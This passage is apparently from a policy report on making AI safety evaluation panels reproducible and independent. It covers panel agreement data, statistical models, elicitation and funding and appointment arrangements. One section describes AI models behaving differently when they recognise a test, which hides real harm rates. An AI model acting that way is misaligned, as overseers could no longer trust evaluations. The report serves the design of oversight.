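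*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger repeat of the experiment at the 2021 conference. It analyses 882 papers, each with two copies. Every copy had its own reviewers, an area chair to run the discussion and a senior area chair to oversee it, none of whom knew that a second copy existed. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1%, so kappa was about 0.34. This slightly overstates the agreement, because it counts as agreement 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Leaving these out lowers kappa to about 0.31.

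The organisers asked the chairs about the papers on which the two committees had disagreed. In 48% of the responses, the chair said that the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7%, the chair thought the other committee was right. In some cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. On 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

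The conference also asked reviewers to flag papers that raised ethical concerns. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. If we count all 882 papers, the committees agreed on almost 96% of them, yet kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only about 0.11.

A safety panel might do better than these committees because it compares evidence with a stated standard, whereas NeurIPS reviewers choose the best quarter of a large field and partly judge how interesting a paper is. But the committees were much worse at deciding which few papers raise an ethical concern than at ranking papers, and that task is closer to a safety panel's work.

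Cortes and Lawrence also tried to find out whether the 2014 decisions were right by counting each paper's citations after seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' quality scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. Citations are a poor measure of quality, and reviewers weren't trying to predict them. Still, the result suggests that the reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones.

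### Does discussion make panels agree?

Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, recruited 42 experienced reviewers for four simulated review panels of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The panels worked from a shared pool of 25 real applications for cancer research grants. Three members of a panel read each of its applications closely and scored it from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discussed the top-ranked half, and every member gave those applications a final score.

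Discussion made the members of each panel agree much more, with the average alpha within a panel rising from 0.09 to 0.67. But between panels, alpha fell from 0.23 to −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Among 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the average gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring panels grew from 0.7 points to 1.3 (*p* = 0.051). One application started with average scores of 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3 in the three panels that discussed it. After discussion, its assigned reviewers gave it 2.0, 2.7 and 5.0.

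This is partly because each panel worked out its own meaning for the numbers. The NIH scale attaches adjectives such as "exceptional" and "outstanding" to its scores, but leaves reviewers to decide how they differ. In one meeting, three reviewers gave an application a 4, and the chair remarked that this was a very good score given the serious concerns they had raised. All three changed it to the less favourable 5. Another panel could have heard the same concerns and kept the 4. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports that the more scores converged within panels, the more they tended to diverge between panels, with a correlation of about 0.6 in strength.

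The NIH procedure also produced some of the agreement within panels. After the three assigned reviewers announced their final scores, other members were expected to score within that range or say that they were going outside it. However, agreement among the assigned reviewers alone also rose, from 0.09 to 0.55. The low agreement between panels is harder to interpret, because the panels discussed only their better applications, which may have differed little in quality. The study is strong evidence that discussion can create agreement that another panel would not share, but with only four panels, it is weak evidence of how often discussion makes panels diverge.

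Other experiments suggest that discussion more often leaves agreement between panels almost unchanged. Pier and colleagues describe a 2012 study in Finland, in which Fogelholm and colleagues randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels and gave both the same 65 medical research applications. Discussion did not improve the reliability of the reviewers' independent evaluations. At NeurIPS in 2021, the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews, and 0.586 after authors had replied and reviewers had talked. Discussion may also change few decisions relative to its cost. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that it moves only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line.

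Two panels may disagree because individual reviewers often do. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) found that an application's result seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* reports reliabilities of about 0.2 for a single reviewer in several studies, including 0.23 in Fogelholm's.

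Agreement can be high, though. In an Australian experiment, two panels considered the same 60 applications for early-career funding and agreed on 83% of them, with a chance-adjusted agreement of 0.75. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement in a European Union grant scheme, both before and after reviewers met. Clearer criteria or an easier mix of applications could explain these results, but the evidence does not show which.

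Safety panels still have reason to talk, because discussion can pass on what one expert knows, as the tests of the IDEA protocol suggest. But agreement at the end of a meeting is weak evidence of what another panel would decide. To find that out, organisers have to compare the judgements of panels that never spoke to each other.

### Several small bodies or one large one?

Suppose a government can pay for 15 evaluators. It could put them all in one body, or create three bodies of five that judge the same systems separately and average their ratings. A simple statistical model shows what is at stake. It splits the rating that a member gives a system into four parts:

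rating = overall average + true difference of this system + this body's own view of this system + this member's error

The last three parts vary independently, with variances *S*, *B* and *E*. *S* measures true differences between systems. *B* measures disagreement between whole bodies, for example when one body's members have persuaded one another to read a standard leniently. *E* measures individual error.

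Averaging over *b* bodies divides *B* by *b*. Averaging over *m* members in each body divides *E* by the total number of people, *bm*. If a fresh set of bodies rated the same systems, the two averages would have only the true differences in common, so the correlation between them would be

reliability = *S* / (*S* + *B*/*b* + *E*/(*bm*))

With the illustrative values *S* = 1, *B* = 0.5 and *E* = 2, a single body with five members has a reliability of 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.4) = 0.53. The table gives the results for other arrangements.

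| Arrangement | People | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One body of five | 5 | 0.53 |
| One body of fifteen | 15 | 0.61 |
| One body of unlimited size | Unlimited | 0.67 |
| Two bodies of five | 10 | 0.69 |
| Three bodies of five | 15 | 0.77 |
| Five bodies of three | 15 | 0.81 |

Adding members to a body reduces individual error but does not change the body's shared view. With these values, ten people in two bodies are more reliable than any number of people in one. This is the best statistical argument for starting with several small bodies, provided that they judge some of the same systems. If each body examines different developers, *B* does not average out, and a developer's result depends on which body it gets.

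The NeurIPS data allow a rough check on whether *B* matters in practice. Cortes and Lawrence split the variance of reviewers' scores into 1.28 for what reviewers of the same paper had in common, 0.24 for each reviewer's general harshness, and 1.27 for each reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. If the common part had reflected only the paper, the average scores of two three-reviewer committees would have had a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75, after correcting for harshness. The actual correlation was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065.

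If the whole gap comes from views shared within a committee, *S* is about 0.94, *B* about 0.34 and *E* about 1.27. One committee of 15 would then have a reliability of 0.69, and three committees of five would have 0.82. Cortes and Lawrence did not make this calculation, and other features of the scoring could explain some of the gap, but it suggests that the illustrative values are plausible.

Using several bodies has less advantage if there is little disagreement between bodies beyond that between individual evaluators. With *B* = 0.05, one body of fifteen has a reliability of 0.85 and three bodies of five have 0.87, a gain that would hardly justify three sets of staff and security arrangements. Splitting people up can also leave a body without the expertise it needs. If only one of the 15 evaluators is a chemist, two of the three bodies will judge the chemical weapons case without one.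 That would raise *B*, although in the illustration *B* would have to triple from 0.5 to 1.5 before three bodies of five became no better than one of fifteen.

A more serious failure occurs when all the bodies share a mistake, as members of one panel can. Suppose a common error adds a variance of 0.5 to every body's ratings, perhaps because they all rely on the same faulty test. The average ratings from two separate sets of three bodies would then have a correlation of 0.83 instead of 0.77, but only 56% of the variation in those averages would reflect true differences between systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning that close ties between AI evaluators and company staff could produce an ideological "monoculture", which would make three bodies less independent than they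 looked.

Averaging is also wrong when only one panel has found a real problem. If one panel discovers that the developer marked harmful answers as harmless and two panels miss it, averaging their ratings will hide this. NeurIPS sensibly accepted a duplicated paper if either committee recommended it, unless there was a "fatal flaw", and it rejected four papers on that ground. Safety bodies should likewise exchange reasons after recording their separate verdicts, and check any serious flaw that only one of them reports before combining the ratings.

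### Why the same AI system can give different results

So far, every panel has judged the same evidence. If each body also commissions its own tests, the results can differ before anyone judges them.

Models usually choose their words partly at random. Testers can reduce this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, but the International Network warns that answers still vary, for instance because of how a provider groups requests for processing. Paskov and colleagues cite an experiment in which ten runs of the same set of science questions gave noticeably different scores. Chance affects scores more when a test has few tasks. If a model has a 50% chance of completing each of 20 tasks, two teams that each test it once will get success rates at least 20 percentage points apart about 27% of the time.

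The system may also have changed between the tests. Developers update models, and companies that host the same model may compress it or limit how much text it can read at once, sometimes without making it obvious. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore tie each finding to a specific version, its connected tools and its intended use, and require a new review when the model changes. The International Network advises evaluators to record the model version, provider, settings and test code, and to keep full logs of the model's answers and the marking. A second panel needs these records to tell whether it is judging the same system.

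Evaluators also differ in how hard they work to draw out a model's abilities, a process called elicitation. A model might solve 20% of hacking tasks with a plain instruction, and 60% after a team has spent weeks improving the instructions and giving it better tools. Both figures may be accurate, but a panel that wants to know what a determined attacker could do needs the second. If every team had to use the plain instruction, their results would agree but wouldn't show the panel what such an attacker could do.

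The International Network's guidance deals with this by separating how evaluators get answers from a model from how they mark them. Every model should be marked the same way, but instructions and settings may need to vary if the aim is to find the most that each model can do. Under the guidance, evaluators should also improve their instructions on one set of questions and report results from another. Otherwise, a team may fit its instructions to those questions and overstate the model's ability.

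Repeating an evaluation cannot correct the error that arises when a model behaves differently under test. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of requests that look like a test, and to 10% of requests in ordinary use. Ten teams could run the test and ten panels could read the results, and all of them would agree on about 1%, a tenth of the rate in ordinary use.

Some models write out their reasoning, and testers can search it for remarks about being tested. The International Network asks evaluators to report such remarks and discuss how they affect the result. But it cautions that a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, and that measuring this is an open research problem. A panel should therefore ask how closely the test resembled normal use, and whether records of actual use show the same behaviour. If it has no evidence on either question, it should limit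 its verdict to the model's behaviour under test.

### Joint tests by government institutes

The International Network's members have come closest to having separate teams test the same AI systems. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, several languages, and whether its answers stayed faithful to a supplied text. In 2025, a larger group of members tested two models in ten languages and then tested AI agents.

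These exercises were mainly meant to improve test methods, and they do not yield a figure comparable with the 23% disagreement at NeurIPS. In the language tests, institutes worked largely in their own countries' languages, so any difference between the French and Japanese results could have come from the model, the translation or the people marking the answers.

A future exercise could separate disagreement caused by testing from disagreement caused by judgement. Three institutes would each test the same model in the same language and save the full records, and each would then mark all three sets, giving nine scores. Differences in one institute's scores across the three sets would come from the testing, while differences between institutes' scores for the same set would come from judgement. Three panels could then read identical evidence packs based on the results.

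It is difficult to give a second panel enough information to repeat an evaluation. The Canadian institute argues, in AISI's summary, that evaluators should explain their aims and methods clearly but withhold sensitive material, such as datasets on chemical weapons and ways of defeating safeguards. An outsider may then be unable to repeat the most important tests, but a second standing body whose members already have clearance could.

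### Making judgements more reproducible

The easiest remedy is an anchored rating scale, which describes what each score means and gives an example. A severity rating of 3 might mean that "the answer saves a trained person several days of work but leaves out at least one step that stops most untrained people". A rating of 4 would mean that the answer includes that step. Anchors should come from outside any single panel, because the NIH experiment suggests that panels given only vague adjectives will invent their own anchors. Cortes and Lawrence also recommend replacing a single quality score with separate scores for clarity, rigour, significance and originality, combined by an agreed rule.

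Changing the kind of people on a panel may help less. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found several links between reviewers' agreement and factors such as their experience, expertise and similarity to one another, but most were small. Larger changes in membership can still matter. *Peer review of health research funding proposals* describes a US funding round in which patients and other stakeholders influenced the final scores. Only 13 of the final top 25 proposals had been in the top 25 after the first phase of review. Duplicate panels should therefore have the same mix of members, unless the purpose is to learn what a different mix would decide.

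Anchors can make panels agree without making them right, so a body also needs seeded cases. The organisers could alter a sound evidence pack so that the developer appears to have marked ten harmful answers as harmless, then see whether the panel notices. They also need unaltered packs, since a panel that objects to everything would otherwise get a perfect score. If a panel catches eight of ten planted faults and wrongly rejects one of ten sound packs, readers have some idea of how much to trust it. Organisers can plant only faults they already understand, so good results are limited evidence about new dangers.

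Proficiency testing extends this to several organisations. An outside provider gives them all the same cases and compares their answers with a reference answer. Kalkar and colleagues recommend borrowing the practice from forensic science. They suggest using providers that meet ISO/IEC 17043:2023, an international standard on the competence and impartiality of test providers. Where possible, the provider should hide the tests in routine work, because evaluators who know they are being tested may take more care than usual, just as models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

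Passing a proficiency test shows only that an evaluator can apply a method properly. Kalkar and colleagues point out that it doesn't show that the method supports the claim people want to make. For example, every laboratory in a scheme might correctly count a model's harmful answers to a standard list of questions, even though real attackers ask different ones. Someone must separately compare the method's results with evidence from outside the test. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to admit when no reliable method exists.

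Seeded cases have to be simple enough to have known answers, so only duplicate panels can show how much verdicts vary on the difficult cases that matter most. A standing body could send a random share of its real cases to a second panel, without telling either panel which ones. At NeurIPS, duplicating a tenth of the papers added about a tenth to the work of reviewing. The added work would be proportionately the same for a safety body, but it will judge so few cases that its early estimates of agreement will be very imprecise.

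A developer that knew about both panels could distort the comparison by putting more effort into answering the friendlier one. Something similar happened at NeurIPS, which asked researchers whose papers were duplicated to answer both sets of reviews independently. Some put much more effort into the copy they thought more likely to succeed, and for 50 papers they replied only to the committee that had given the higher average score. The developer should therefore submit one written response to both panels' questions, and the organisers should give each panel the whole response.

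When duplicate panels disagree, the organisers need to find out why before they act. The NeurIPS survey suggests three common reasons, each needing a different response. If the case is borderline, the body should say so. If one panel missed a fact, both panels should reconsider the case with that fact included. If the panels interpreted the standard differently, the body should publish both interpretations and clarify the standard for future cases.

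### Can panels agree too much?

Pressure to agree can hide uncertainty. A body that publishes its kappa every year has an incentive to choose easy cases, recruit people who think alike and write rules so rigid that nobody needs to use judgement. It could also instruct its panels to ignore anything the rules do not mention. Agreement would rise, but the chemist who noticed the mislabelled answers would be unable to take them into account.

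Some disagreement is useful information. The *Registered report protocol* for the Norwegian study notes that no reviewer can have a complete overview of a field, and that disagreement arising from different expertise is to some extent desirable. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if committees are going to make errors, it may be better for the errors to vary. A good but unusual paper rejected by one committee then has a chance with another, whereas a prejudice shared by every committee would shut it out everywhere. The argument is weaker for safety, because a developer that can choose among inconsistent panels will look for one that would approve a dangerous system. It still supports having several bodies with different members, as long as the developer cannot choose between them.

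The remedies above can avoid most of this danger if they standardise the question, the evidence and the meaning of the scale, but leave the answer open. Organisers should measure reproducibility on members' private first ratings as well as on the final verdicts. A body should never ask two panels to negotiate a joint verdict. If four of five members pass a safeguard in one panel and only two of five pass it in the other, a reader learns more from the two votes and the reasons for them than from a joint statement, negotiated afterwards, that the safeguard is broadly adequate.

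## Who should appoint and pay the evaluators?

A developer that can choose its own panel has an advantage even if every panel is honest. Suppose a safeguard is inadequate, and each panel has a 10% chance of passing it by mistake. If the developer can consult five independent panels and publish only the best verdict, its chance of getting at least one pass rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41%.

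Payment is also a problem. The California legislator Rebbecca Bauer-Kahan pointed out in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess, which can create a conflict of interest.

Other industries have had this problem for decades, and one experiment suggests it can be fixed. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in India that changed who chose, paid and checked pollution auditors. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limits.

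### How a customer's money bends a verdict

Credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis are the usual example of evaluators chosen and paid by the companies whose products they evaluate. Banks bundled home loans into securities and paid an agency to rate how safe the securities were. As Kalkar and colleagues describe, a bank that did not get the top rating, AAA, from one agency went to another that would give it. A strict agency lost that fee and probably later ones too, while investors bore the losses from inflated ratings. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky loans, and investors relied on those ratings without knowing how many agencies the bank had tried. When the housing market collapsed, the securities fell sharply in value and the agencies slashed their ratings.

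This can happen without anyone lying, because rating a complicated security takes judgement, and an analyst who settles each doubtful point in the customer's favour can end up far from the truth. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that fit this account. One found that an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and that the gap in accuracy predicted later downgrades. The other compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

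A simple model shows what a reform has to change. Let *g* be the amount by which a lenient report raises the evaluator's chance of keeping the customer, *V* the value of that customer's future work, *d* the chance that someone exposes the leniency, and *L* the evaluator's loss if that happens. Leniency pays when

*gV* > *dL*

For example, if leniency raises an evaluator's chance of keeping $10 million of future work by 30 percentage points, it is worth $3 million. If the chance of exposure is 5% and exposure would cost $40 million, the expected penalty is $2 million, so the evaluator gains by being lenient. Re-checking the evaluator's work could raise the chance of exposure to 20% and the expected penalty to $8 million. Alternatively, someone other than the customer could assign the work, which would reduce *g* to zero.

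Frontier AI is a bad market for evaluators in this respect. It has only a few developers, so losing one customer could cost an evaluator much of its income. Serious harm from a model may also be rare or hard to trace to a poor evaluation, which would keep *d* low.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required outside audits of its dirtier factories since 1996. Under the original system, each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured air and water pollution three times a year and reported to the factory and the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could audit at most 15 factories a year, and an audit firm could work for the same factory for no more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates.

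Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 factories for two years. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000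 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just under it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The effect remained when the researchers compared each firm's audits under the two systems, so it did not come merely from attracting more honest firms.

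Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treated group than in the comparison group about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest factories improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered most. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the re-checks. If nobody re-checked the work, a factory could bribe the auditor it was assigned. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of the measurements. The old rules already included certification and rotation, which many people now recommend for AI evaluators, but these had not prevented widespread false reporting.

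The effect would probably be smaller in frontier AI. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later and get a comparable number, but it can't measure catastrophic risk that way. Gujarat's factories also had to accept the audits, and the regulator could fine them or shut them down. Without such penalties, honest reports might not have reduced pollution.

Parts of the design still transfer well. For example, a second team could rerun a random fifth of a developer's tests. Accuracy bonuses are riskier. A body could reasonably pay bonuses for accuracy on seeded cases, which have known answers, but a bonus for agreeing with a second panel would reward members for guessing what that panel will say.

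### How evaluators are paid in 2026

Anthropic's largest arrangement leaves all the main decisions about money with the developer. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, but thinks funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

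ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the arrangement is not exclusive, so Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can hire other evaluators. Other customers would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic. But Accenture is investing heavily in a service that only a few companies can buy, so it has a strong reason to keep each of them satisfied.

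On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on the minimum conditions for independence. They wrote that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that the evaluator's pay should not depend on its findings. A flat fee formally meets the last condition, but a developer can still decline to renew the contract after a critical report. Accenture may have difficulty meeting the condition on other business, because it earns part of its revenue by helping companies and governments deploy AI.

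METR relies mainly on donations. It raised $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Its funders include foundations, individuals and Britain's AISI, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. METR has not accepted money from AI companies, so OpenAI did not pay for its research into the Hugging Face incident. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers.

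METR accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies whose models it tests. Without it, METR would have to spend donations on the tests, but the companies could withdraw the free use, or access to unreleased models, after a dispute. Donors can also create conflicts of interest. AFP reports that critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

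Dependence on one large donor is a separate risk. The research group Epoch AI, for example, lists a single donation of $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026 (*Funders*). Such a donor may never interfere, but an organisation that relies on it might have to dismiss staff if the donor's priorities changed.

Philanthropic funding also doesn't stop a developer from choosing who evaluates it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi called OpenAI's four embedded assessors good picks, but OpenAI could choose more lenient ones next time.

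### Who pays, who chooses and who can cut the money?

These powers don't have to belong to the same party. The table compares two current arrangements with the voluntary fund that *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes, and with four institutions outside AI that Kalkar and colleagues describe.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluators | Who can cut the money |
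|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract (Anthropic and Accenture) | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Philanthropy (METR) | Mostly donors | The developer and evaluator must both agree | The donors |
| Voluntary industry pool (Koivula and Tlaie) | Several developers | The fund | Each developer, by leaving |
| Compulsory fee (US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board) | Listed companies and broker-dealers | Companies hire their own auditors, whom the board inspects | Public authorities, but not one company |
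| Company-funded trust (Meta's Oversight Board) | Meta | The trust's company, not Meta, holds members' contracts | Meta, by ending its top-ups |
| Joint funding (Health Effects Institute) | The US government and vehicle makers | Independent committees judge the research | Either funder, for its share |
| Review ordered by a regulator (UK "skilled persons") | The firm under review | The regulator or the firm | The firm cannot avoid paying for a required review |

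The American accounting board is a good precedent for a compulsory fee, but not for stopping companies from choosing their auditors. Congress created the board in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, to oversee auditors of listed companies. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

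Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts, shows how far a company can limit its own control over a body it funds. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board for six years. Trustees with fixed terms must agree before anyone can end a board member's contract. Meta therefore cannot take the money back to punish a member for an unwelcome decision, but it can let the fund run out, so the protection weakens as the next payment approaches.

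The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, separates the people who fund research from those who judge it. One committee oversees the research and another reviews it, independently of the funders and of each other. The institute gets money from both government and industry, so losing one source need not close it. An AI safety body funded the same way would have this advantage too, although a change of government could still hurt it.

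In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can order a financial firm to pay for an outside review by a "skilled person", and can appoint the reviewer itself. This suggests that letting a company pay for its own review is tolerable if the company cannot refuse the review and someone else chooses the reviewer. A reviewer chosen by the company has more reason to go easy on it.

### Competing proposals for AI

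The main proposals differ on whether developers may choose their evaluators, whether contributions should be compulsory, and how much power the industry should have over the body that evaluates it.

Supporters of developer choice want private evaluators to compete under government licence, an approach that legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls "regulatory markets". They argue that private evaluators understand the technology better than officials do, and that competition will keep their standards up to date. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, objects that evaluators would have a financial reason to relax those standards. Under most current bills for licensed evaluators, including the FRONTIER Act, developers would typically choose and pay them. A licensing authority could punish lenient evaluators, as Gujarat's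 regulator could, but it would have to detect the leniency first.

The essay instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a risk would lose its own money, so it would have a reason to assess the developer honestly. This could work well for frequent, limited harms, such as hacking incidents that cost a few million dollars, but it is much less convincing for catastrophes. An insurer with $5 billion can lose only 1% of the damage from a $500 billion accident, so it has little reason to worry about the rest. Koivula and Tlaie also warn that AI risks are hard to insure because they can be systemic and global.

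Koivula and Tlaie want developers to pay into a common fund voluntarily. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which was roughly $10 million to $50 million per company at the time. A non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and the fund would select and pay the assessors, who would rotate between companies. The proposal needs no legislation, but a developer that expects a critical report can stop contributing.

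Kalkar and colleagues would require companies to pay into a fund but give them no role in governing it. A public or independent body would license evaluators, and a separately governed administrator would collect the fees and assign the work. Evaluators would submit plans for each job, and a committee would reject evaluators without the necessary skills or security before comparing prices. The developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but could not pick a replacement.

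The administrator would pay evaluators when they completed agreed stages of the work, without needing to see their findings. A protected reserve would fund repeat tests and incident reviews, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. This design is the most complete and the closest to the one that worked in Gujarat, but most of the institutions it requires do not exist yet. It would also give one administrator great power over evaluators' incomes, so the administrator would need outside supervision and public rules for assigning work.

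In July 2026 Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body, funded by industry and supervised by government. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers under the SEC's supervision. Developers would submit models for review up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first, but later required to release a model in the United States.

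FINRA requires public members of its board to outnumber industry representatives. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, warn that this may not be enough, because public members can acquire interests that draw them away from the public's priorities. They would keep AI company money from influencing the standards. Under their proposal, developers could pay for shared testing tools, while institutions with a record of public-interest work would conduct the evaluations. Developers would also commit money and model access together for several years, so that neither is easy to withdraw.

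Separating these budgets is sensible because a standard affects every later verdict. If developers help set the acceptable rate of harmful answers at 5% instead of 1%, even an independent panel will pass unsafe systems.

### Appointing and removing panel members

Independent funding does not help much if a developer can remove a critical panel member. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. It cites NASA, where a separate team checks software that astronauts' lives depend on. The team has its own managers and budget, so the project being checked controls neither the team's work nor its money.

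A standing body could be a non-profit, a trust or a public agency. A public agency can have legal powers, but political changes and government salary limits may weaken it. A non-profit is easier to set up, but it is not automatically independent, since a developer could sit on its board or provide most of its income. The safest private arrangement is a non-profit whose governing documents exclude developers from the board and whose money is held in a separate trust.

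A small committee could make the first appointments, with each member nominated by a different institution, such as a university, a measurement laboratory and a civil-society group. Developers could comment on candidates' qualifications and conflicts of interest, but should not have a vote. The committee would choose a pool of specialists, and the organisers could then draw each panel by lot from those with suitable skills and no conflicts. This keeps the random assignment used in Gujarat while ensuring that a panel on chemical weapons includes a chemist.

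Panel members should have fixed, non-renewable terms. A member who hopes for reappointment faces much the same pressure as an auditor who hopes for another contract. Staggered three-year terms would keep some experienced members on the panel. The body should be able to remove a member early only for stated reasons, such as leaking secrets or hiding a conflict of interest, and people independent of both the developers and the body's management should decide.

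Recusal rules keep members off cases in which they have a stake. Kalkar and colleagues endorse excluding anyone who directly owns shares in the company under review or whose immediate family does. This will affect many of the best candidates, because former employees of AI companies often hold shares they cannot sell for some time. If each specialist had an independent 30% chance of a conflict with a particular developer, a pool with two chemists would have no eligible chemist for 9% of cases. A third chemist would reduce this to about 3%. The pool therefore needs several people in each essential field.

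The prospect of a future job is also a conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie worry that assessors will join companies they have evaluated, as regulators sometimes do. A cooling-off period could bar members from working for a developer for a year after judging its systems. A longer bar would give more protection, but it could deter specialists whose main alternative employers are AI companies. The body could shorten the bar for members who judged only one minor case, or pay members more to compensate for it.

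Developers want a different restriction. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the measures under discussion for embedded evaluators include barring anyone working inside one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but applying it to panels would stop them from comparing developers. Panel members do not need to work inside any company. They could judge several developers' evidence packs under a strict duty of confidentiality, without the daily access that most worries the companies.

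The body should also be barred from selling advice to developers. Before Enron collapsed, its auditor Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the company, and Koivula and Tlaie attribute Andersen's failure to act on signs of fraud to its reluctance to lose those fees. American law has since restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar ban on AI evaluators selling remediation or advice to the companies they evaluate. An evaluator that assessed a safeguard it had advised on would also be judging its own work.

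Such a ban would affect some of the most useful current work, including the help Goodfire's researchers will give with OpenAI's training runs. That work can continue, but the same researchers should not sit on a panel that decides whether the training was safe. A panel can explain why a safeguard failed and leave the repair to the developer or another firm.

Financial interests are much easier to identify than political or ideological ones. A body can ask about shares and consulting fees, but excluding everyone with a strong opinion about AI risk would rule out most of the people who understand it. Publishing members' relevant affiliations and choosing people with different views is more practical than looking for members with no views.

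### What a pilot can do without a new law

A small pilot cannot impose a fee or force a developer to accept a panel, but it can use contracts to create a prepaid fund. Donors and any willing developers would pay for the whole pilot before the first case, and a non-profit host would hold the money in a separate account. An unfavourable verdict would not entitle contributors to a refund. The organisers would draw the panels by lot, pay members a flat fee for completed work and have a second panel judge a random share of the cases.

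Philanthropic money is the best choice for panel members' fees because the amounts are small. At the $1,000 a day assumed earlier, 20 cases with five members working two days on each would cost $200,000 in fees. Testing, staff and security would cost more, and developers could contribute to those through the pool. No contributor should provide so much that the pilot would have to close if that contributor withdrew.

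Voluntary schemes can grow into stronger ones. More than 20 German entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect steam boilers after a fatal brewery explosion in 1865, and it became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks examined one another through their clearing house and could suspend or expel members that failed. Legislation later took over this kind of supervision. These examples are all successes, so they don't show how many similar schemes died out.

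The pilot would not be fully independent of developers, for two reasons. First, developers would decide whether to join, so the most careful companies might volunteer while those with the most to hide stayed out. Second, developers could refuse to take part again, so members who wanted the body to survive might soften their verdicts towards the end. The contracts could reduce this second problem by committing each developer to a fixed number of cases in advance and letting the body announce any early withdrawal.

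## What must evaluators be allowed to see?

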